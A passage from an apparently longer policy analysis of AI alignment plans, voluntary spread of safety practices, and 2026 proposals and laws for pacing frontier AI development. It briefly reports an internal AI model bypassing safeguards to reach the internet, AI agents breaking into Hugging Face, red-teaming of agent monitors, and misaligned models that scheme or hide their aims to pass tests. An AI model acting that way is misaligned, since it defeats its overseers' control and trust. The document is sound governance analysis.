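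Hobbhahn sets two minimum requirements. The company must secure its models and research secrets to at least SL4, and the first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research must not be successfully *scheming* (secretly working against its developers). Security is the part of his plan that most directly addresses less careful developers, who might steal a model and ignore the company's precautions. Reaching that level within three months would also be hard, given how long Karnofsky thinks Anthropic would need to protect its models from states.

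In Hobbhahn's default scenario, only one or a few projects are close to AGI, almost certainly in the United States and with government protection. They keep their best models from the public and use them to do perhaps 100 years' worth of safety research in less than a year. They then use the results to align their next systems.

Hobbhahn calls this a minimal stable solution, but recent lags between developers make it look unstable. If the research takes ten months and a trailing developer is six months behind, that developer will have the same kind of AI four months before the research is finished. It may use that AI to build something more capable rather than to do safety research. The leader could share its early results or use its AI for defence, but the plan includes neither. Hobbhahn lists "sufficiently good international AI governance" among the assumptions he doesn't elaborate on,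 so he doesn't claim to have dealt with this problem.

Hobbhahn's plan also asks developers to accept a high alignment tax. He wants them all to agree to keep AI systems' written reasoning understandable and faithful to their real reasons, so that people can monitor it, even if this doubles the cost of ordinary uses and raises the cost of high-stakes ones up to fivefold. On Leike's measure, those are taxes of 100% and up to 400%, and Leike feared that even 10% might be prohibitive. Hobbhahn admits that a company unwilling to pause for more than three months might not accept such costs either. A company that cares less about safety would be even less likely to accept them.

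### Solving one company's problem

One criticism of these plans is that they are presented as solving the problem for the world when they solve it for only one company. Even if Bowman's method works perfectly at Anthropic, a rival that uses only two of his checks, or none, can still cause a catastrophe. Bowman expects his approach to make "a good outcome likely", which is a prediction about the world and not just about Anthropic's models. That prediction is justified only if other developers do something similar or if Anthropic's aligned systems can protect everyone from those that don't, and he argues for neither.

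This criticism applies less to Hobbhahn because he claims much less. He says his suggestions are nowhere near sufficient, and he wants AI companies to publish detailed plans so that governments, academics and others can improve them.

Technical researchers can fairly reply that they have to leave part of the problem to governments, because they can't regulate competitors or negotiate treaties themselves. A treaty that requires companies to align their systems is also of little use if nobody knows how. Better methods make regulation easier by lowering the alignment tax and giving inspectors something to check for. It would be unreasonable to reject a good method for detecting misalignment because its inventor had no plan for getting developers in China to use it.

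But the technical and political parts can't be entirely separate, because competition affects how much evidence of safety a technical plan requires. Bowman gives up on a deeper understanding of alignment partly because he expects regulation to remain weak. If governments then do little because they believe the companies have a technical plan, companies and governments are each relying on the other to do what they have left out.

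Technical researchers could reduce this risk by stating what they need from everyone else. Hobbhahn comes closest to doing this. He specifies a maximum delay, a level of security, and how much developers should give up for understandable reasoning, and a government could try to make every developer meet the last two. Bowman's condition that developers have "however much time is needed" is reasonable, but a government couldn't write it into a law or treaty without knowing roughly how long that is.

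## Whether safety practices spread without being required

If researchers find a working alignment solution and no government requires it, other developers might still copy it. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei describes how careful companies can influence the rest of the industry without any law, through what he calls a "Race to the Top".

### Amodei's race to the top

Amodei says this idea led to the founding of Anthropic. A company that built AI carefully would make its competitors' models safer as well as its own. Competitors could adopt the safety methods it published, and would want to match its responsible practices because those practices attract talented people. The company's published risk analyses would also help the public oversee the industry. Amodei says he doesn't mean a race to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

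His main example is recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done this, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

Competition for researchers could plausibly spread safety practices among companies that recruit from the same small group. It would have less effect on a Chinese company whose recruits are unlikely to have an offer from Anthropic, and none on someone who downloads an open-weight model. It is also easier for a company to become interested in a practice than to adopt it.

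Amodei thinks the effect is stronger when the careful company is ahead, but still works to some extent when it is behind. He acknowledges that a careful company in the lead also speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy, despite many mistakes.

### Practices that spread

Training on human feedback spread furthest. OpenAI made InstructGPT its default model for customers in January 2022. Meta used the method for its open-weight Llama 2 in July 2023, and Alibaba used it for its Qwen models two months later. The method spread without a requirement because people preferred the trained models. But competitors had less reason to copy the part of the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, for example, follow instructions well but also comply with requests to develop cyberattacks.

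Safety frameworks spread more slowly. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), sixteen companies at a May 2024 summit in Seoul promised to write one, and four more did so later. Twelve of the twenty had published a framework by December 2025, 27 months after Anthropic published its own. None of the twelve is Chinese. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the French company Mistral and three Chinese companies, including Z.ai, among those that had not published the framework they promised.

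The frameworks also differ in content. All twelve describe safeguards for deployed models, but only eight specify when the company would halt development. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them on 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so companies that copied the idea of a framework mostly didn't copy the best parts of one another's. The scores cover what companies have written, which may not match what they do.

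The number of companies with frontier AI safety frameworks more than doubled during 2025, according to MLex's *More companies publishing frontier AI safety frameworks, report shows* (2025). It is hard to say how much of this growth was voluntary, because in the same year the European Union published a code of practice that asks for such frameworks, and California made them compulsory for large developers.

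### Practices that mostly stayed with the leaders

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June, and seven outside experts assign the grades. The table shows the overall grades and three of the practices the institute looked for.

| Company | Overall grade | Safety framework | Reported tests for biological misuse | Reported outside testing before release |
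|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | No | No | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | No | No | No |
| xAI | F | Yes | Yes, but limited | No |
| DeepSeek | F | No | No | No |
| Mistral | F | No | No | No |

Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, and OpenAI followed in July. Meta had done so too by June 2026, after its tests couldn't rule out that its model Muse Spark would substantially help people make chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards took two months to reach OpenAI and about a year to reach Meta. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3.1 Pro for the same danger and concluded that the model was still below the company's threshold.

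Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, the four companies without a framework, would find some of these safeguards hard to copy because they release open-weight models. Anthropic, for example, runs filters alongside its models on servers it controls, but users can run an open-weight model without any filter. The four companies would therefore need safeguards built into the model itself.

Even the leading companies sometimes drop an expensive practice. The most direct test of whether a model helps people make weapons is a controlled trial comparing people who have the model with people who don't. Anthropic ran such trials for Claude Opus 4.6, but not for Opus 4.7. The Future of Life Institute found that none of the nine companies had run one for the flagship model it examined. Trials are slow, and a company that releases a new model every few months may replace the tested one before the results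 arrive.

Published risk assessments have spread about as far as frameworks. Google DeepMind and Meta have published long reports assessing particular models against their own frameworks, and OpenAI includes similar assessments in the documents it publishes with its models. xAI covers the subject in a few pages. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers' transparency about their models declined in 2025, after improving the year before.

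All four leading companies let outsiders test models before release, though on different terms. Meta's outside tests were complete before it used its model widely inside the company, but OpenAI's were not. Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no such tests. Closer scrutiny is rarer. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. None of the nine companies reported an independent review of its own dangerous-capability tests for its flagship model.

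In autumn 2026 Amodei proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this on its own and has begun working with some evaluators. The US government then took up related ideas. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Because the government is already involved, it may never become clear whether competitors would have copied Anthropic voluntarily.

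If good practices were spreading well, the companies at the bottom of the index should be catching up. Eight of the nine companies were also graded in the previous edition, in December 2025. Since then, Meta's grade has risen, the grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek have fallen, and the other three have stayed the same.

The comparison has weaknesses. The institute added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, which could have lowered grades without any company becoming less careful. It also relies mostly on public information, so a company gets little credit for precautions it doesn't disclose. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe, which measures a company's opinions more than its precautions. Still, whether a framework or test is missing doesn't depend on the reviewers'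 judgement.

### Why developers adopt a practice

Developers have mostly adopted practices that benefit them, that a government requires, or that take little money or effort. Human feedback, for example, made their products better. Chinese companies file their algorithms with regulators and label AI-generated content because they can lose up to 5% of their turnover or their place in app stores if they break the rules. As of June 2026, China had no binding national rule on catastrophic risks from frontier AI, and none of the three Chinese companies in the index had published a framework for managing those risks.

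Mistral came last in the Future of Life Institute's index even though it is based in the European Union, which has some of the strictest AI rules, so passing a law may not be enough. But the deadlines for complying with some of those rules had not yet passed when the institute collected its evidence, so Mistral's grade is weak evidence of what enforcement would achieve.

Low cost doesn't guarantee adoption either. Stelling and colleagues found that the gap between the best practice and the median was largest in governance, which covers who makes decisions about risk and who checks them. Appointing a senior executive to oversee risk costs an AI company very little money and needs no scientific breakthrough, yet only Anthropic described such a role in detail, and the median company scored zero. Companies probably hold back because these practices limit what their leaders can do, which the leaders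 may mind more than the expense.

Companies would have some reason of their own to adopt an alignment solution for much more capable AI, since none wants an AI that sabotages its research or steals from its customers. But a misaligned AI that hides its aims could be just as pleasant to use as an aligned one. Competitors might then copy the parts of the solution that improve everyday behaviour and leave out expensive checks on whether the model is really aligned, much as some of them copied the helpfulness that human feedback produces but fewer of the refusals.

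Nobody knows how burdensome an alignment solution would be to adopt, because nobody has one yet. Many developers might adopt it within months if it were an easy change to training data, but the record suggests that only a few would if it required constant monitoring, repeated retraining or a long delay before release.

Voluntary adoption may also be too slow. Training with human feedback took 18 months to spread from InstructGPT to Llama 2, and safeguards against biological misuse took up to a year to reach two of the richest companies in the field. Most estimates put trailing developers three to ten months behind the leaders. If an alignment solution spread at the same speed, some trailing developers could build dangerous AI before adopting it. A frightening incident might speed up adoption, but planners can't count on a survivable incident that is frightening enough to change minds.

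### Whether optional safety research favours reckless developers

Some advocates of regulation argue that safety research can do harm if nobody has to use its results. In their view, careful companies adopt each new safeguard and slow down while reckless ones ignore it and pull ahead, so the leading company ends up more reckless than it would have been without the research. The argument depends on four premises, and the evidence supports some much better than others.

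The best-supported claim is that careful companies adopt more safeguards than reckless ones when adoption is optional. The index shows this clearly, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. The report also notes that outsiders have done little to check whether companies follow their frameworks, so the real differences between companies could be larger or smaller than the published ones.

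There is also fairly good evidence that reckless developers are more dangerous than careful ones with equally capable models. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that leading models differ widely in how safely they behave when they act on their own, with open-weight models doing worst. But a careful company with a much stronger model could be the greater danger. Several of the index's reviewers described Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with the best grades, as "racing towards recursive self-improvement".

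The argument also assumes that more capable companies progress faster, so a small advantage grows. Until recently this was doubtful, because Chinese companies stayed only about seven months behind on average. METR's evidence that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research makes the assumption more plausible. If the assumption is right, falling slightly behind will hurt a careful company more than it used to.

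The weakest premise is that caution leaves a company behind its reckless rivals. The four companies with the best safety grades are the four whose models Epoch AI found almost level at the top in May 2026, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all failed. Caution could still be holding the leaders back, since a rich company can afford both more safeguards and more compute. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in 2026, and Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract when it refused to allow unrestricted use of its models. But these setbacks have so far been small compared with other differences between companies. A safeguard that slowed a company by a tenth would put it 1.2 months further behind an otherwise equal rival each year, while Claude Fable 5.2 alone was about four months of progress ahead of the previous record.

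Much more expensive safeguards could change this. So far, though, careful companies under pressure have tended to loosen their promises. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the voluntary system as eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

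One of the institute's reviewers blamed Anthropic's retreat for undermining safety frameworks "across the board". If so, Amodei is right that other companies follow Anthropic's example, but they also follow it when Anthropic weakens its commitments. The dates don't fit this explanation very well, because Google DeepMind and OpenAI made some of their safeguards depend on what competitors do in February and April 2025, about a year before Anthropic dropped its promise to stop. All three were probably responding to the same competition.

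The argument is therefore probably wrong about how the danger arises, at least so far, because careful companies have become less willing to stop without a reckless one overtaking them. That is still a reason to want regulation, but not a good reason to do less safety research. The argument also assumes that all safety research makes caution more burdensome. If research makes a safeguard less burdensome, the safeguard slows careful companies down less and reckless ones have less reason to refuse it. Research that only adds another burdensome check will probably help only the companies that are already careful, unless a government makes the others use it.

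## Slowing every developer by law: the proposals and rules of 2026

A law can make companies use a safeguard they would never adopt voluntarily. If every developer has to use it, reckless companies can't gain an advantage over careful ones by refusing. Dario Amodei asked for such laws in two essays in the autumn of 2026.

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing AI down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers would have learned little from them about controlling stronger ones. He changed his mind because AI began advancing much faster around the summer of 2026, mainly by helping to build its own successors, and because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents that is no better aligned than OpenAI's could take over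 the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He calls his proposal *pacing* the frontier. Companies would keep training models and making progress, but they would have to take enough time to align and safeguard each model. Outsiders would confirm that they had.

### Amodei's three steps

The first step is for every frontier company to let in embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has begun to do. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post on the essay, adds that the evaluators could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove some confidential material, but the evaluators could say publicly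 when a removal mattered. This step comes first because nobody can rely on a rival's promise to slow down without a way to check it.

In the second step, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. They need a government's help because competitors who agree to slow down together may break antitrust law. According to Parekh, Amodei wants regulation that covers every American frontier company, along with voluntary standards and an antitrust waiver. He prefers "checkpoints", which tie a safety requirement to a capability. For example, a model that can escape from common sandboxes (isolated environments for testing software) would need certified alignment properties before its developer could release it.

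The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, above all China's. Parekh lists four possible agreements with Beijing that Amodei considers:

- a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, which he thinks feasible
- testing before release through a global standards body, which would be hard to enforce
- a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modelled on the SALT agreements that limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles, which might just be possible
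- a full pause, which is unlikely any time soon

Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei wants the United States to stop selling China advanced chips and the machines that make them. He also asks for a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres in other countries.

### The five principles of a federal law

On 30 November, in the second essay, Amodei outlined a federal law based on five principles. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

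The first principle would require companies to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and to disclose serious incidents. Covering training and internal use matters because a misaligned model can do harm inside a company before any customer sees it. Under the second, government agencies or third parties they license would test the models and could block both releases and internal training. The third would make embedded evaluators compulsory. The fourth is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and the fifth is pacing.

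CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes two ways Amodei thinks a government could set the pace of AI development. It could limit the compute companies spend on AI research, or it could stop them from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds until safety and security have improved to match. Amodei is open to both but prefers the second because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology. He suggests that Congress could let a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when a pause is warranted.

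The choice between compute limits and capability thresholds affects developers' incentive to adopt an alignment solution. A compute limit slows a careful company as much as a careless one. Under capability thresholds, the first company to solve alignment can proceed first, so refusing the solution delays a company. Once a good solution exists, the federal body could deny permission to train to any company that doesn't use it or something equally good.

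Until then, the principles leave it to the agency to decide how much improvement in safety is enough for a given increase in capability. Its decisions would be only as good as the available tests, and a capable model that hides its aims might pass them.

### How the speed limit would work

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) quotes the proposal at length. Amodei regards AI research by AI as a range of activities. At one end is routine work that companies have given models for years, such as writing code to filter data. At the other end is what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding. He thinks no company should do this, so he needs a rule that separates it from the routine work.

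Under his rule, a company that trains a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could extend the waiting period substantially. The company could still do research with its older models in the meantime.

How much the rule slows a company therefore depends on how much better the new model is at research. If the new model would make research *k* times as fast as the old one does, waiting *w* days and working at the old speed sets the company back by w(1−1/k) days. For a model that would speed research up by a quarter, a 90-day wait sets the company back 18 days. The setback is 45 days if the model would double the speed, and 81 days if it would make research ten times as fast. The rule has little effect on ordinary progress but greatly slows a runaway acceleration,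 which is what Amodei wants.

The wait also limits how many generations of AI can follow one another in a year, if each has to help build the next. A 90-day wait allows at most about four generations, and a 60-day wait about six. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted would allow 26.

A company could try to evade the rule by making many small improvements, none of them "significant". It could also describe capability research as something else, since the same model may write code for both safety experiments and training runs. Parekh reports that in September Amodei himself considered limits on companies' internal use of AI for AI research easier to game than checkpoints. Embedded evaluators who can read the records of what a model worked on would make evasion harder, so the fourth principle depends heavily on the third.

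### How much time a slowdown could gain

Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and believes developers could greatly reduce the risk by spending that time on alignment.

Waiting periods alone might not provide it. Häggström supposes, generously in his view, that Anthropic is six generations of models away from being unable to stop its AI. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. Under the proposed law, six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 360 to 540 days, or roughly 12 to 18 months, which matches Amodei's hope. But that total assumes that research stops completely during each wait. If each new model would double the speed of research, the same six waits would gain only six to nine months. The rest would have to come from longer waits or from the fifth principle.

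The delay from a law that binds only American companies is also limited by their lead over China. If a Chinese developer would reach the dangerous level six months after the American ones, the law can delay that moment by at most six months. According to Parekh, Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. An American law could therefore gain about a year at best, the low end of his "year or two", unless China slows down too or falls further behind.

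Amodei recognises this limit, which is why a plan for slowing down includes export controls. Parekh reports that Amodei wants the American lead to be as large as possible because it determines how far democracies can slow down, and that he gives a window of three to five years. The limit may also be less strict than the calculation implies, because Chinese developers who learn partly from American models will have less to learn from if the American frontier slows.

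### Whom the law would bind

The law would work best on Anthropic's American rivals. OpenAI, Google and xAI would have to go through the same tests and waiting periods as Anthropic, whatever their leaders think of the danger. A company could no longer justify weak safeguards by pointing to a domestic competitor with weaker ones.

Small developers would be exempt as long as they are well behind the frontier, which keeps advancing. If AI becomes able to cause a catastrophe in 2027, a small company might be able to build equally capable AI in 2029 and still be far enough behind the leaders to be exempt, so the law would not cover AI it was meant to control. A fixed capability threshold that applies to any developer who reaches it would avoid this.

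A publisher of open-weight models would have to pass the tests only if it is close to the frontier and American, or at least within reach of American law. The government's power to block a release is especially valuable for these models, because it can't do anything after they are released. The principles don't apply to people who already have a copy of a model's parameters, or to the Chinese companies that publish the best open-weight models.

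The law does not apply to foreign states, so the plan deals with them through negotiation and by restricting their supply of chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists three bills that Amodei supports for this purpose, known as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

Some developers not covered by the five principles would still face state law and lawsuits. Amodei wants the federal law to be mainly a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with AI legislation. Liability can make a small developer more careful, but it does little to deter a company that couldn't pay for the damage, and a criminal using an open-weight model will probably ignore it.

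### What the companies did without a law

Anthropic took some of these steps on its own. It moved pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) quotes Amodei saying the decision was not a reaction to a safety incident. If Anthropic thinks in January that its safety and security work hasn't come far enough, it will wait longer.

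Anthropic announced separate limits on models it had already trained. It has paused general releases until its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, are good enough. It also restricted internal use of one frontier model while it did further testing and improved its monitoring. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Parekh notes that Anthropic may still use the model for safety and security work during that time, and that the company calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

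Anthropic moved staff from capability work to safety as well as delaying its next model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that dozens of engineers and researchers had switched from making Anthropic's models more capable to safety and security work in recent months. More than 100 others were following them, including some of the most senior people in capability research. Anthropic had also fixed over 18,000 security issues it found in its own systems.

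Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which is fair, since a six-week standstill would use up half of a three-month lead. But the 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest period he proposes for the law, and he is apparently unwilling to wait longer unless his competitors have to do the same. Anthropic may go further soon, because its October roadmap includes the goal of having a policy on the pace of development by January 2027.

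OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay on the same day as Amodei's second one. They proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Amodei's plan restricts how fast companies may develop AI and under what conditions, but sets no maximum level of intelligence. A maximum would be easier to explain to the public but harder to enforce, because regulators would need an agreed measure of intelligence beyond the human level.

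Parekh writes that Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all endorsed the September essay within hours. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips, opposed a slowdown. Endorsing the essay is easy before there is a bill, but it is a good sign that the leaders whom a law would restrict did not reject it.

Pressure also comes from inside the frontier companies, where employees published an open letter on pacing the frontier. In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. These employees have seen models that outsiders have not, so their fears deserve some weight, although we can't tell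 from a news report how many share them. If Amodei is right that companies respond to what recruits care about, employees may also have more influence than most critics.

### What existing rules can force a developer to do

No US law in force limits the speed of recursive self-improvement or creates a licensing system for frontier AI. The table shows the main existing rules.

| Rule | Who it covers | What it requires | Penalty | Status |
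|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, much as in California | Publish safety protocols; report incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | In force from January 2027 |
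| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Any company that puts such a model on the EU market, with extra duties for "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations | With systemic risk: test the model, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
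| US executive order of June 2026 | Developers of the most capable models | Give the government access up to 30 days before release | None | Voluntary |
| US export controls | Technology the government decides to control | Stop supplying it without permission | Fines and, for wilful violations, prison | Binding |

California's law requires a large developer to write a framework explaining how it deals with catastrophic risks, and the state's attorney general can sue if the developer doesn't follow it. But the law sets no minimum standard for the framework, so a company can comply fully with a weak one. The maximum fine is also tiny for the largest companies. Anthropic, for example, raised $81 billion in its November share sale, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

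New York nearly adopted a stronger rule. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the law closer to California's.

The European Union has much more power over an unwilling company. A developer with a turnover of €30 billion could face a fine of up to €900 million, and the European Commission can order it to reduce a model's risks or withdraw the model from the EU market. These rules apply wherever the company is based. But they exempt military and national security uses, and they mostly take effect when a model reaches the market, so they do little to restrict a model that a company uses only for its own research outside Europe.

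The EU exempts developers of open-source models from most of the usual technical documentation, although they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. They lose the exemption if the model poses a systemic risk, so a Chinese company that offers a very capable open-weight model in Europe has the same safety duties as Google. The Commission can order the company to withdraw the model but can't delete the copies that people have already downloaded. Under the Commission's guidelines, somebody who modifies a model normally counts as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original, and removing a model's safeguards takes far less than that.

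Thresholds based on training compute also become outdated. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched with 10²⁵ in about 27 months. The newer model would use a tenth of the compute in California's threshold and would be right at the EU's. The Commission can classify a model below the EU threshold as posing a systemic risk, but this helps only if somebody notices the model in time.

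The American government showed in June 2026 that it can stop a company much faster than any of these laws would. On 10 June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted to go beyond the new executive order and require testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Two days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and did not allow them back until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an analysis on the legal site Lawfare, described the result as licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

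Export controls are probably the strongest existing tool against a reckless American developer, but their use is unpredictable. According to Parekh, the government acted on a report that users could bypass the models' safeguards, and outside experts said the same weakness affected every frontier model. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework. Companies can't prepare for a standard they haven't seen, and officials can stop a careful company while ignoring a careless one. Export controls are also of little use once a developer has published a model's parameters, because they generally don't apply to publicly available software.

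The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is weaker because it recommends steps without legally requiring them. Amodei says it "advocated similar steps across the industry", meaning steps like his embedded evaluators. The White House has set a 31 December deadline for developers to hire safety auditors, and their response will show how far they follow such requests.

On 30 November, Britain's Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, made a broader proposal, that nations agree humans must always keep control of AI. His office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group that includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Nobody has signed the compact yet, so it has no penalties and binds no developer. It could still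 give the governments that matter most a place to discuss common rules, which none of the laws in the table does.

Under the rules of 2026, California could make a company use a working alignment solution only if the company had promised to in its own framework. The European Commission could argue that a company that ignores a proven method hasn't done enough to reduce systemic risk, and could keep its model off the European market. The US government could probably stop an American company from releasing its model. No government could use these rules to stop a Chinese state project or to make someone who has downloaded a model install the solution.

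### Would a slowdown help China?

Opponents of a slowdown can argue that it would hand the lead to China. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei replies that the United States has other ways to hold China back and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees. Whether this is right depends on how long the precautions take. A six-week delay is small compared with a gap of 6 to 12 months, but a delay of a year or two would be at least as long as the gap itself.

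Amodei accepts the objection for a longer halt. In the second essay, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. A week later, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that Amodei would support a pause if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China.

In China's first response, its commerce ministry attacked the September essay, dismissing it, in Stan's summary, as a Cold War script. Amodei is asking Beijing to cooperate on safety while asking Washington to cut off Beijing's chips, so the Chinese government may well suspect that the first request serves the second. But a country that is falling behind has more reason to accept a deal that slows the leader. American officials have not been much more receptive. Parekh says Washington called the plan a hoax.

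Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a slightly better model turns into military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics would count for so little. He adds that if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh all of these, it isn't obvious that the United States would still control its own AI.

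A plan that relies on export controls should answer these questions, but the case for slowing down doesn't depend on the answers. A Chinese company that can build very capable AI without aligning it is dangerous even if China never leads in anything, and an American company that does the same is just as dangerous. Fear of misaligned AI is therefore a reason to inspect and slow every developer, but keeping one country ahead needs a separate argument.

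### Would companies be policing themselves?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei is asking the public to trust the AI industry to regulate itself. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks admit supervisors because the government makes them. He also argues that evaluators paid by the companies or their investors wouldn't be independent, and that evaluators who earn a fifth of what the people at the next desk earn will eventually apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose the fraud at its client Enron.

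Karpf wrote this before the second essay, in which Amodei asks Congress to make evaluators compulsory and to give testers the power to block training. That proposal answers half of the objection but leaves open how to pay the evaluators. A law could settle this by following the model of some American bank supervision, in which banks pay fees to an agency and the agency pays the supervisors.

He also suspects that the proposals favour Anthropic, because they would impose on everyone what Anthropic already does. That suspicion fits the proposal for evaluators better than the speed limit, since a 60-day wait would restrict Anthropic far more than its own 14-day wait. But a rule that slows all companies equally tends to preserve their order, and by Karpf's account Anthropic is currently winning.

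The request for an antitrust exemption has drawn similar suspicion. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it "a ruse". The suspicion has some basis, because companies that may legally agree to slow down might also agree on other things. If Congress sets the waiting period by law, the companies don't have to agree on anything, so only the voluntary version of the plan needs an exemption.

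### Is the plan too weak?

Häggström objects that the plan still leads to disaster. He compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 km/h, but changed this to 85 after reading about the 14 days. He thinks the driver should stop. In his view, a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, without first asking its competitors for guarantees.

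This is one side of a debate over whether companies should "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", or SURA. Amodei replies that he believes AI can be built safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. If he is right, slowing down and insisting on safeguards is reasonable, but if he is wrong, a wait of 60 to 90 days between generations only postpones the catastrophe, unless the agency uses its power to extend the wait for as long as alignment takes. Häggström doesn't say what would stop OpenAI or a Chinese company from continuing after Anthropic had stopped, apart from the awareness that stopping might raise. The law Amodei supports would at least bind OpenAI, but only if Congress passes it.

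## Using a lead of a few months

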